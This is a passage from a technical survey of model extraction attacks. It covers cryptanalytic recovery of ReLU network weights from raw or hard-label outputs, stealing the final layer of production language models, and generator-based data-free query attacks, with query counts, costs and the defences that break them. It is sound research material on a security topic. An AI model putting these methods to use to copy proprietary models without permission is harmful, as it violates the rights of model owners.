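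Jagielski and colleagues proved that a small network can output zero on all but a tiny share of inputs, which an attacker is unlikely to find. If each input feature can take 256 values, a network with layers of 12 units can require on the order of $256^4$ queries, about 4.3 billion. Practical attacks that calculate the weights therefore assume that the victim network has no behavior confined to so few inputs.

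### Finding a neuron from a bend

Most of these attacks target networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is therefore piecewise linear. Along any straight line through the input space, it rises or falls at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, where its slope changes abruptly.

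Suppose the victim has one input and one hidden unit:

$$v(x) = 3\max(2x-4,\,0) + 1$$

The attacker sends 0 and 1 and gets 1 both times, so the output is flat on the left. The inputs 5 and 6 return 19 and 25, so on the right the output follows the line $6x - 11$. The two lines meet at $x = 2$. A fifth query, at 2, returns 1 as predicted, which suggests that there is only one bend. If the value had been different, the attacker would have split the interval and searched each half. The attacker now has

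$$s(x) = 6\max(x-2,\,0) + 1$$

This is the same function with different weights.

With many inputs, the attacker draws a random line through the input space and looks for bends along it. At each bend, the attacker changes one input at a time by a tiny amount and measures how the slope differs on the two sides. All the other units contribute equally to both sides and cancel out. If the unit has incoming weights $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and outgoing weight $c$, the difference along input $j$ is $c\,a_j$, apart from its sign. Dividing two such differences removes $c$:

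$$\frac{c\,a_j}{c\,a_k} = \frac{a_j}{a_k}$$

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) note in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that the geometry resembles Baum's method for threshold units. A threshold unit has no slope to measure, so Baum and Lang had to find as many boundary points as the unit had inputs, whereas one bend can be enough for a ReLU.

A bend alone does not show on which side the unit is active. In the example, we can tell because the output is flat on the side where the unit is inactive. In a larger network, other units make the output slope on both sides, and $6\max(x-2,0)$ produces the same change of slope as $6\max(2-x,0)$. For a single hidden layer with fewer units than inputs, Jagielski and colleagues solve this by finding an input at which every unit outputs 0. They then raise and lower the total reaching one unit. The output changes only when the total rises,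 which reveals the sign of the unit's weights.

As with logistic regression, the inputs need not be realistic. Jagielski and colleagues got essentially the same results for digit classifiers and photograph classifiers with the same number of parameters.

### From gradients to raw outputs

Milli and colleagues studied a service that returns the gradient as an explanation of each decision, so each reply contains the slopes for all inputs. They proved that an attacker could recover a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units in roughly $h \log h$ queries, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, the attacker must estimate each of the $d$ slopes separately, which takes roughly $dh \log h$ queries. The proof assumes exact outputs. Jagielski and colleagues point out that nobody had implemented the attack.

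Milli and colleagues trained substitutes to match the victim's gradients as well as its outputs. With real digits as queries, a substitute for a small convolutional network needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 when it had only the outputs. With random noise as queries, the substitute reached 84% after 10 queries with gradients, but only 71% after 10,000 without them. On small colour photographs, the corresponding figures for noise were 50% and 11%. A gradient describes how the victim's output changes in every direction around a query, which seems to make up for some of the information that noise queries lack.

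Jagielski and colleagues needed no gradients, but their attack used the network's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, at 64-bit precision (about 16 significant digits). The victim networks had one hidden layer. Copying a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and copying one with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million. The smaller copy matched its victim on all 10,000 test digits, and the larger one matched on all but two.

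Errors were a bigger problem in larger networks. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong, which also made the unit's bias wrong, and the unit applies that bias to every input. Jagielski and colleagues corrected these errors by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training the remaining parameters on data. With this correction, a copy of a network with 400,000 parameters reached 99.31% fidelity after about 4.8 million queries.

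Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the attack to deeper networks by treating the victim like a cipher and its weights like the secret key. They again assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could choose any input and received raw 64-bit outputs. The table shows some of their results. The last column is an upper bound on the difference between the victim's and the extracted model's outputs anywhere in the tested region.

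| Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25,120 | 602,000 | $6\times10^{-9}$ |
| 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | $4\times10^{-8}$ |
| 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | $4\times10^{-12}$ |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | $7\times10^{-13}$ |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | $9\times10^{-8}$ |

For networks of the first two sizes, the reported worst-case errors of the 2019 attack are about 23 and 34. A copy can therefore agree with the victim on nearly every test digit and still be far from functionally equivalent to it.

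In a deeper network, a bend may come from any layer. Bends from the same first-layer unit give the same weights, whereas bends from deeper units usually give inconsistent results, so the attacker keeps the weights that recur. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute the second layer's inputs and repeat the process. Typically about half of the earlier units are off at any bend, which hides the weights on their connections, so the attacker has to combine several bends from each unit.

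### Rounding errors, signs and depth

Small errors grow from layer to layer. According to Carlini and colleagues, an error of one millionth in the first layer becomes about one ten-thousandth in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. Before moving to the next layer, they corrected the current one by predicting where its bends should be and querying the victim to find their actual positions.

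They had no efficient way to find the signs in most deeper layers, so they tried every combination, which means about a million for a layer of 20 units and $2^{256}$ for a layer of 256. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test. At a bend, the attacker pushes the unit's total up and then down. The output tends to change more when the push is toward the active side, and repeating the test at about 200 points usually determines the sign. For a photograph classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights, finding all the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

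That experiment assumed the attacker already knew everything about the weights except the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that in practice no method could efficiently recover weights beyond the third hidden layer. One reason was that bends from deeper units sometimes gave consistent results, so the attack treated them as units of the layer it was working on. After fixing this and other problems, they ran the complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. With 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

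The share of recovered weights can make a copy look better than it is. In a test that attacked each layer of a digit network separately, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues used about 209 million queries to recover 99.71% of the weights that could affect the output, but only 74% of the input space was unaffected by the missing weights. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, while a single missing weight deeper in the network can affect many inputs. The method could not recover some weights, however many bends it used, because one unit was always off wherever the unit it fed into had a bend.

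### Rounded outputs and hard labels

A service can stop the attacks on raw outputs quite easily, for example by rounding the outputs. The attacker must take steps small enough to stay within one linear piece. If the slope changes by 6 at a bend, a step of one millionth changes the output by only 0.000006 more on one side than on the other, and rounding to four decimal places hides this. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regression survived such rounding because that model has no bends, so the attacker could use inputs far apart. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per colour, would also prevent steps as small as one millionth. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise or returning only labels easily breaks their attack.

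An attacker who sees only hard labels can't measure the slopes of the network's outputs directly, but can still trace the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, where some unit switches on or off. The attacker can find the boundary by bisection, follow it to a fold and measure the angles of the two pieces. With enough folds from the same unit, the attacker can work out its weights.

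In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented the first functionally equivalent attack of this kind and tested it on networks with up to 100,000 parameters. Finding the signs still took exponential time. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) proposed a faster method, but on trained networks they tested the sign step with access to the victim's internals. They later ran a complete attack using only labels, on a network whose weights were specially constructed to make the signs much easier to find.

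*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks of this type. The method finds the signs from folds the attacker has already measured, so this step needs no more queries. The victim networks classified digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The attack recovered every unit except those that were off for at least 99% of random inputs, and the copies agreed with the victims on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

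The four-layer networks took about 5.3 billion queries each and the six-layer ones about 106 billion, or roughly 265,000 queries per fold. At Google's minimum price in 2016, even the cheaper attack would cost about $2.7 million. Pal and colleagues used 30,000 public photographs to make a hard-label copy of a digit classifier that reached 97.4% fidelity on real digits. That score is not directly comparable with Ito and colleagues' score, which measures agreement on noise, because a unit that is almost always off for noise might matter for real digits. Still, an attacker who only wants a working digit classifier would clearly do better with the photographs.

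Researchers are also relaxing other limits. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the grouping of folds by several orders of magnitude and extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who do not know the victim's architecture. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no bends to find, which makes them a more basic obstacle.

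### The final layer of a language model

Attackers can also recover part of a much larger model. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible next word or word piece. There are far more scores than internal numbers, so the scores for all prompts must follow a pattern set by that layer's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this pattern to recover the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, up to changes that the earlier layers could cancel out. They found that the internal list contained 1,024 numbers for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the length of the list for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. The pattern also holds for meaningless prompts, so the queries did not have to resemble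 ordinary use. The attack does not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation.

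## From 2020: training a generator to write the queries

Plain noise fails against most photograph classifiers, and the attacks that recover weights work only on small networks. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), usually called DFME, introduced another way to compute queries from scratch at about the same time. Both attacks train a second network, a generator, to produce images on which the substitute and the victim disagree, and then train the substitute on the victim's outputs for those images. Both papers describe their attacks as data-free because the generator starts from random weights and never receives a real image, although researchers disagree about what the term covers.

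The idea came from knowledge distillation, in which the owner of a large model trains a smaller one to imitate it. An attacker can't look inside the large model as its owner can, so the attacker's version needs more queries.

### Training on disagreement

The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. If $V$ and $S$ are the outputs of the victim and the substitute, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are, the attack pursues two opposite goals:

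$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(V(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_z$ means the average over random inputs to the generator. Training the generator raises this average, and training the substitute lowers it. The attack alternates between them:

1. Generate a batch of images and estimate how each pixel should change to increase the disagreement.
2. Adjust the generator's weights so that its images change in that direction.
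3. Generate new images, send them to the victim and train the substitute to match the outputs. Do this several times.
4. Return to step 1 until the query budget runs out.

DFME measures disagreement by adding up the differences between the two models' raw scores for each class. The victim returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the scores by taking the probabilities' logarithms and subtracting their mean. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and the recovered scores are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. This works because the raw scores of the networks that Truong and colleagues examined averaged almost exactly zero. Without subtracting the mean, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 73.2% accuracy instead of 88.1%.

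MAZE instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. DFME reached only 76.7% with that measure. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the divergence's gradient, which almost vanishes as the substitute gets close to the victim and leaves the generator with little guidance.

### The cost of a hidden gradient

To improve the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of the disagreement, which depends partly on the victim's hidden weights. Measuring it one pixel value at a time would take 3,073 queries for a single colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Both groups instead moved the whole image a tiny distance in a few random directions and measured how the disagreement changed. If $f(x)$ is the disagreement on image $x$, the estimate is

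$$\hat\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{f(x+\epsilon u_i)-f(x)}{\epsilon}\;u_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values (3,072), each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1, $\epsilon$ is a step of 0.001, and $m$ is the number of directions.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1). Along the random direction (0.6, 0.8), the disagreement rises at a rate of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The estimate is 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.12, 4.16). It greatly exaggerates the gradient for the second pixel, but a small step in the estimated direction still increases the disagreement. Averaging over many random directions would bring the estimate close to (3, 1). For an image with 3,072 values, a single direction gives a much rougher estimate.

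Each image costs $m+1$ queries, one for the original and one for each direction. With a batch of $B$ images, $n_G$ generator updates and $n_S$ substitute updates, a round costs

$$B\,\big[n_G(m+1)+n_S\big]$$

DFME uses $B=256$, $n_G=1$, $n_S=5$ and $m=1$, so each round takes 256 × 7 = 1,792 queries: 512 to estimate the gradient and 1,280 to train the substitute. A budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 rounds. MAZE uses batches of 128 and ten directions, so each round takes 2,048 queries, of which only 640 train the substitute.

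Rough gradient estimates were good enough. DFME needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten. MAZE did worse on CIFAR-10 with one direction than with ten, but when Kariyappa and colleagues gave it the victim's exact gradients, its accuracy rose by an average of only 3.8% at budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, and hardly at all at 30 million.

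### Accuracy after millions of queries

The next table compares the two attacks. The house numbers come from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street photographs.

| Attack | Victim's task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | House numbers | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 99% |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 92% |
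| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% | 94% |
| MAZE | House numbers | 30 million | 95.3% | 94.3% | 99% |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% | 97% |
| MAZE | Traffic signs | 30 million | 97.4% | 88.3% | 91% |
| MAZE | Clothing | 30 million | 91.0% | 82.9% | 91% |

At Google's minimum price in 2016, 20 million queries would cost $10,000. For house numbers, about 5 million queries, less than MAZE's full budget, were enough for the copied model to reach 95% of the victim's accuracy.

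Kariyappa and colleagues also report that, on three of the four tasks, MAZE beat an attack that used public photographs. That attack sent only the 50,000 or 60,000 training images of another dataset, so MAZE had at least 500 times as many queries. On traffic signs, the attack with photographs still produced the better copy (89.9%).

Truong and colleagues could not reproduce MAZE's result on CIFAR-10. Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code, so Truong's group worked from the published description, and their best version reached 45.6%.

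### How similar the attacker's images must be

To show why an attacker might want a generator, Truong and colleagues tested how closely existing images must resemble the victim's data for extraction to work. They sent the victim up to 50,000 different images from each source and trained a substitute on the probabilities it returned. The table gives the substitutes' accuracy.

| Images sent | CIFAR-10 victim | House-number victim |
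|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.5% | – |
| House numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| House numbers, five of the ten digits only | – | 96.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories, drawn from the same collection as CIFAR-10. Truong and colleagues also tested blends of CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers or handwritten digits. The copy got worse as the share of CIFAR-10 in the blend fell.

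Truong and colleagues conclude that similarity is critical when the victim's task is complex. Their results fit this, but also fit the view that variety matters instead. Images of house numbers and handwritten digits vary little, like the retina scans that made poor queries in Atli and colleagues' experiments, and Truong and colleagues did not try a varied pool such as ImageNet. When the victim was trained on house numbers, DFME's 2 million generated images gave a slightly worse copy than 50,000 unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs.

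### Using the substitute's gradient instead

DFME and MAZE both need the victim's output probabilities. If the victim returns only labels, moving an image by 0.001 almost never changes the output, so the attacker learns nothing about the gradient. Zi Wang published a method for this hard-label setting in 2021, but Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu report in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* that it took about 4 billion queries and reached only 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

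Their own attack, DFMS, dropped the disagreement objective and trained the generator without querying the victim. The generator first learned to imitate 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. A third network, the discriminator, learned to tell drawn pictures from generated ones, while the generator learned to make them harder to tell apart. The attack also used the substitute's gradient, which the attacker can compute exactly, to steer the generator toward images of every class. With 8 million hard labels, the substitute reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Replacing the drawn shapes with real photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes raised this to 92.1%.

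*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) returned to disagreement but measured it between two substitutes. Both learn from the same queries and differ only in their random starting weights and small variations in computation. The generator learns to make images to which the two assign different probabilities. If one labels an image a cat and the other a dog, at least one of them must differ from the victim, and the victim's answer will help to correct it. Query by committee had used the same principle in 1992 to choose among existing inputs. But two substitutes that make the same mistake do not disagree, so nothing steers the generator toward that mistake. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* also trains the generator on disagreement between two substitutes.

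DisGUIDE uses every query to train the substitutes. It also stores up to a million old queries and keeps retraining on them, which requires no new queries. On average, it matched DFME's 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 3.1 million queries instead of 20 million. Gradient estimation had used only 29% of DFME's queries, so removing it cannot explain the whole reduction. Exact gradients and the reuse of old queries probably explain much of the rest. MAZE also retrained on old queries, and Kariyappa and colleagues found that this improved its accuracy by an average of 7.3%.

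*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended DisGUIDE by using eight generators instead of one. In each round, the attack generates 1,000 images and sends 250 of them to the victim. It picks equal numbers from each predicted class where possible, preferring images on which the substitutes disagree most. It also stores old queries by class. When the victim returns only labels, the attacker does not need to know the number of classes in advance.

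The table shows the accuracy each group reported for its own attack, with the query budget in millions. The victim models scored 92% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and 77% to 79% on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 89.9% (30) | – | – | – |
| DFME | 88.1% (20) | – | – | – |
| DFMS | 91.2% (20) | 84.5% (8) | – | 43.6% (10) |
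| DisGUIDE | 94.0% (20) | 87.9% (8) | 69.5% (10) | 58.7% (10) |
| CaBaGE | 94.4% (20) | 89.3% (8) | 76.0% (10) | 64.5% (10) |

The DFMS result on CIFAR-100 is for a victim and a substitute with the same design. Under that condition, DisGUIDE reached 62.0%. CaBaGE's fidelity was somewhat higher than its accuracy. When the victim returned only labels, CaBaGE's copies agreed with it on 91.0% of test images for CIFAR-10 and 70.5% for CIFAR-100.

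*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a similar attack called DFHL-RS, which generates images near decision boundaries and reuses them to make fewer queries when the victim returns only labels. The paper also cites one that used generated queries to copy recommender systems.

### Missing classes

A generator can produce nearly the same image whatever random numbers it receives, a failure called mode collapse. Even if the images vary, the victim may put most of them in a few classes, as it often does with noise. This matters more when the victim returns only hard labels, because a list of probabilities gives some information about every class. In a test by Truong and colleagues, images of only five digits were enough to copy a classifier of all ten when the victim returned probabilities.

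Sanyal and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty for unbalanced batches. If $\alpha_k$ is the average probability that the substitute gives to class $k$ over a batch, training the generator also tries to reduce

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\ln\alpha_k$$

With ten classes, this sum is 0 if every image certainly belongs to the same class and −2.30 if the classes are equally common. The penalty raised the copy's accuracy by about six points. However, it relies on the substitute's predictions, because checking the balance with the victim would use up queries. Early in the attack, when the substitute is untrained, a batch that is balanced according to its predictions may be very unbalanced according to the victim's.

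DisGUIDE includes the same penalty, but it still failed against a simple digit classifier when the budget was only 25,000 queries. In their later study, Rosenthal and colleagues measured an accuracy of 11.35% in every run. Of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are 1s, so the copies were evidently labelling every digit "1". Changing only how the attack stored and reused old queries raised the average accuracy to 48.6%. The new version drew equally from every class that the victim had returned and kept the more difficult images for longer. This rebalancing cannot supply a class that the generator has never produced.

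### Small budgets and harder tasks

A budget of 8 million queries is still too expensive for many attackers. In 2023 Jie Zhang, Chen Chen and Lingjuan Lyu introduced IDEAL, an attack designed for between 25,000 and 2 million queries. Unlike DisGUIDE, which looks for disagreement, IDEAL sends generated images that the substitute classifies with high confidence.

Rosenthal and colleagues found that IDEAL's published code made many more queries than the paper counted. The code randomly flipped images and, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also shifted them. It sent these versions to the victim, but they were counted as one query. With nine possible shifts in each direction and an optional flip, a CIFAR image has 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions, so a stated budget of 250,000 queries could have meant up to 40.5 million. When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the extra versions, IDEAL's copies of two CIFAR-10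 classifiers reached only 20.4% and 25.5%.

They then ran DisGUIDE and CaBaGE with the budgets that IDEAL had claimed. They tested several victim designs for each task, and the table shows one of them.

| Victim's task | Classes | Queries | Victim | DisGUIDE | CaBaGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 25,000 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 94.5% |
| House numbers | 10 | 100,000 | 95.3% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
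| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250,000 | 93.9% | 18.1% | 26.0% |
| Subset of ImageNet | 12 | 250,000 | 78.5% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2 million | 77.5% | 32.7% | 43.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 2 million | 59.3% | 11.9% | 15.4% |

At these budgets, a generator may be no better than plain noise. Truong and colleagues' noise attack on a house-number classifier reached 84.1% with 50,000 different images, although the attack received probabilities from the classifier and trained the substitute differently.

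One reason is that the generator starts with no information about images. *DiMEx* (2026) calls this the cold start problem and describes the first queries as pure noise. The substitutes give the generator little guidance at first, because the disagreement between two untrained networks mostly reflects their random starting weights. With 250 queries per round, a budget of 250,000 allows only 1,000 rounds to get past this point.

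When a classifier has more classes, each class gets fewer queries. A balanced batch of 250 contains two or three images for each class of CIFAR-100, and about one for each class of Tiny ImageNet. The effect of image size is less clear. Larger images give the generator more possibilities to search and make gradient estimates rougher in attacks like DFME. But at 250,000 queries, the copies of the ImageNet classifiers were more accurate than those of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, although ImageNet photographs are larger. None of the attacks in these comparisons targeted a classifier of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

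Not all of CaBaGE's additions helped on the harder tasks. With 2 million queries on CIFAR-100, the class-balanced store raised accuracy from 34.7% to 39.0%, and the extra generators raised it to 43.0%. Selecting which images to send added less than a percentage point. On Tiny ImageNet, selection lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 15.4%. These results suggest the variety of the generated images matters more than picking the hardest ones from a batch.

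### Choosing when to stop

An attacker without real images also cannot measure how good the copy is. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and found that the copy's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. Accuracy swings like this because every update to the generator changes the images the copy trains on. An attacker could therefore stop when the copy is much worse and not know it. In Rosenthal and colleagues' original label-only runs on CIFAR-10, the final accuracy was on average only about one point below the best reached during the attack, possibly because their training slowed down toward the end.

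Nguyen and colleagues proposed a steadier method, MetaDFME. In each round, the attack copies the generator, trains the copy for two steps to increase disagreement, and uses it to make the queries. It then moves the original generator's weights $\theta$ part of the way toward the copy's weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\hat\theta - \theta)$$

The original therefore changes gradually and keeps the features that are useful over many rounds. With hard labels, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached about 75% after 2 million queries and 85.2% after 10 million. The copy of the CIFAR-100 classifier reached 56.4% after 10 million.

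These results are better than those of the older attacks in the same study, but the older attacks did much worse there than in their original papers. DFME reached 59.1% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, compared with the 89.9% that Truong and colleagues had reported. DisGUIDE reached 81.8% with 10 million labels, compared with 87.9% with 8 million in its original paper. Nguyen and colleagues say the DisGUIDE experiments had adjusted the victim's pixel range to match the generator's. They did not do this in their own study, which may be one reason for the lower results.

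The attacks seem to depend heavily on their settings, and an attacker has no test images to tune them with. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets don't include tuning. The published accuracies were therefore achieved with good settings, and a real attacker should expect lower accuracy.

### Why meaningless images eventually work

Even late in an attack, the generated images do not look like the victim's photographs. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between their generator's images and CIFAR-10, and Rosenthal and colleagues say the same of the images from DisGUIDE. Copies trained on such images can still classify around 90% of real photographs correctly, whereas a copy trained on noise does no better than guessing.

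A test by Truong and colleagues helps to explain the difference. They kept DFME's usual method but reversed the estimated gradient at random half the time, so that the generator no longer moved steadily toward disagreement. The copy's accuracy never rose above 20%. Having a generator and millions of queries is therefore not enough, and most of DFME's usual accuracy comes from the search for disagreement.

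Noise images all come from the same distribution, so the attacker learns little from more of them after the first few thousand. A generator's images keep changing, because once the substitute matches the victim on one kind of image, further training pushes the generator toward another kind on which they still disagree. The patterns most likely to cause disagreement are probably those that strongly affect the victim's output, and an image can contain many of them without looking like anything recognizable to a person. If so, generated images work for much the same reason as photographs unrelated to the victim's task.

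Realistic images still save a lot of queries. Kariyappa and colleagues tested a version of MAZE in which the attacker had 100 of the victim's training images and trained the generator to imitate them. The generator's images began to resemble traffic signs and cars. To reach 90% of the victim's accuracy, the attack needed 1.25 million queries instead of 30 million on traffic signs, and 10 million instead of 30 million on CIFAR-10. Some newer attacks, including *DiMEx* and the one in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), start with a generator already trained on real images.

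## From 2023: queries from pretrained image and language generators

The generators in DFME and DisGUIDE start from random weights, so the attacks use much of their query budget to find out which images are useful. From 2023, researchers also tried generators that others had already trained on real data, such as Stable Diffusion for images and large language models for text.

Stable Diffusion generates a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps guided by the prompt. A picture generated from the prompt "a photo of a church" is a synthesized query because the church doesn't exist. But its stone and windows look realistic because Stable Diffusion learned from real images, and a victim model probably responds to it much as it would to a photograph. Similarly, a language model's question about asthma combines new wording with patterns from human writing.

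### Pictures from class names

In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Jiacheng Shi and colleagues attacked classifiers of small photographs and of ImageNet subsets. They prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by a class name, generated 200,000 images for each task and shrank them to the victim model's input size.

They first trained the substitute on the pictures, using the class name in each prompt as the correct label, which took no queries. Then they sent the victim some of the pictures, drawn evenly from the classes, and trained the substitute further on the hard labels the victim returned. The table shows task accuracy when the victim was a ResNet-34. DFME and DisGUIDE had the same query budgets.

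| Victim's task | Queries | Victim | DFME | DisGUIDE | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 81.5% |
| ImageNette (10 ImageNet classes) | 1,000 | 92.3% | 10.3% | 11.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageSquawk (10 kinds of bird) | 30 | 92.5% | 10.4% | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.9% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 46.0% |

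The older attacks did no better than guessing, and with 5,000 queries their generators still produced images that were nearly noise. This is unsurprising, because 5,000 queries allow fewer than three rounds of DFME at its usual settings, while DisGUIDE had 20. The result shows that these attacks need large query budgets, but it doesn't contradict earlier claims about them, since their designers never denied this.

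A more serious problem is that the victim contributed very little to the new attack's score. On CIFAR-10, the substitute was already 80.6% accurate before the first query, when it had learned only from generated pictures and copied nothing from the victim. It reached 81.5% with 5,000 queries, 84.2% with 10,000 and 87.9% with 200,000. The attack sent the bird classifier only 30 queries, about three per class, so nearly all of that copy's accuracy must also have come from the first stage.

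Shi and colleagues also ran the attack without the first stage, training only on the victim's answers. With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 47.9%. This result better measures the pictures' value as queries, and it is still far above what DFME or DisGUIDE reached with the same number. On CIFAR-100, with 150,000 queries, leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 43.4%.

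At larger budgets, Shi and colleagues' method does seem to need fewer queries. DisGUIDE's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier had reached 87.9% accuracy in its original paper with 8 million hard labels, 40 times as many as Shi and colleagues used for the same accuracy, although the victims and training differed. Shi and colleagues didn't run their extraction experiments with public photographs, so their results don't show whether generated pictures are better queries. Pal and colleagues' substitute, which started from random weights, had reached 64% fidelity on a similar classifier with 10,000 public photographs and hard labels, but Shi and colleagues measured accuracy rather than fidelity, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

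The copies were also useful for making adversarial examples. With 150,000 hard labels, up to 70.8% of the examples fooled the CIFAR-10 victim, compared with 55.4% for the best rival attack. During the first stage, transferability peaked within five passes through the generated pictures and then declined, even though the copies' accuracy kept rising.

In 2023, Mingwen Shao and colleagues trained substitute models on diffusion-generated images, but only to produce adversarial examples. According to Shi and colleagues, that attack needed many queries because it also tried to infer which images were in the victim's training data.

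To name the victim's classes in a prompt, the attacker must know what they mean, which the attacker in *Knockoff Nets* did not. The attacker can learn a class's name from a service that returns "tench", but not from one that returns "class 17". The generator must also be able to draw the class. A prompt for the third of five grades of retinal damage would be useful only if the generator had learned what distinguishes that grade from the others, and a name like "crane" could produce either birds or machinery. When the names do work, the attacker gets pictures close to the victim's task without searching for a suitable collection.

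### Existing prompts and written prompts

An attacker who wants to copy a language model must also choose between drawing prompts from a fixed pool written by people and having new ones written for the task, usually by a language model. A pool of real conversations covers many subjects in roughly the proportions that people ask about them. New prompts can cover one subject in much more depth, including a subject for which no public collection exists.

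Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in their October 2026 benchmark. Their pool contained 100,000 prompts, 80% of them real users' messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The other 20% came from eleven public sets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. The budgets were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and each larger set of pool prompts included the smaller ones. The attacker saw only the text output of the victim, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

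They tested four attacks at all three budgets:

- SeqKD sends pool prompts unchanged and trains the substitute to reproduce the victim's answers.
- SODA uses the same prompts and answers. It then has the SeqKD copy answer each prompt and trains it to prefer the victim's answer to its own.
- Model Leeching puts pool prompts into templates and trains only on the answer it extracts from each response.
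- QEDKS starts from three seed questions. For a budget of 1,000, it added 498 questions made from templates and 499 follow-up questions, with at most four follow-ups per answer.

Model Leeching's queries are therefore altered natural prompts. QEDKS's queries are technically augmented, but they are close to synthesized ones because 997 new questions come from three seeds.

### How the ranking changed with the budget

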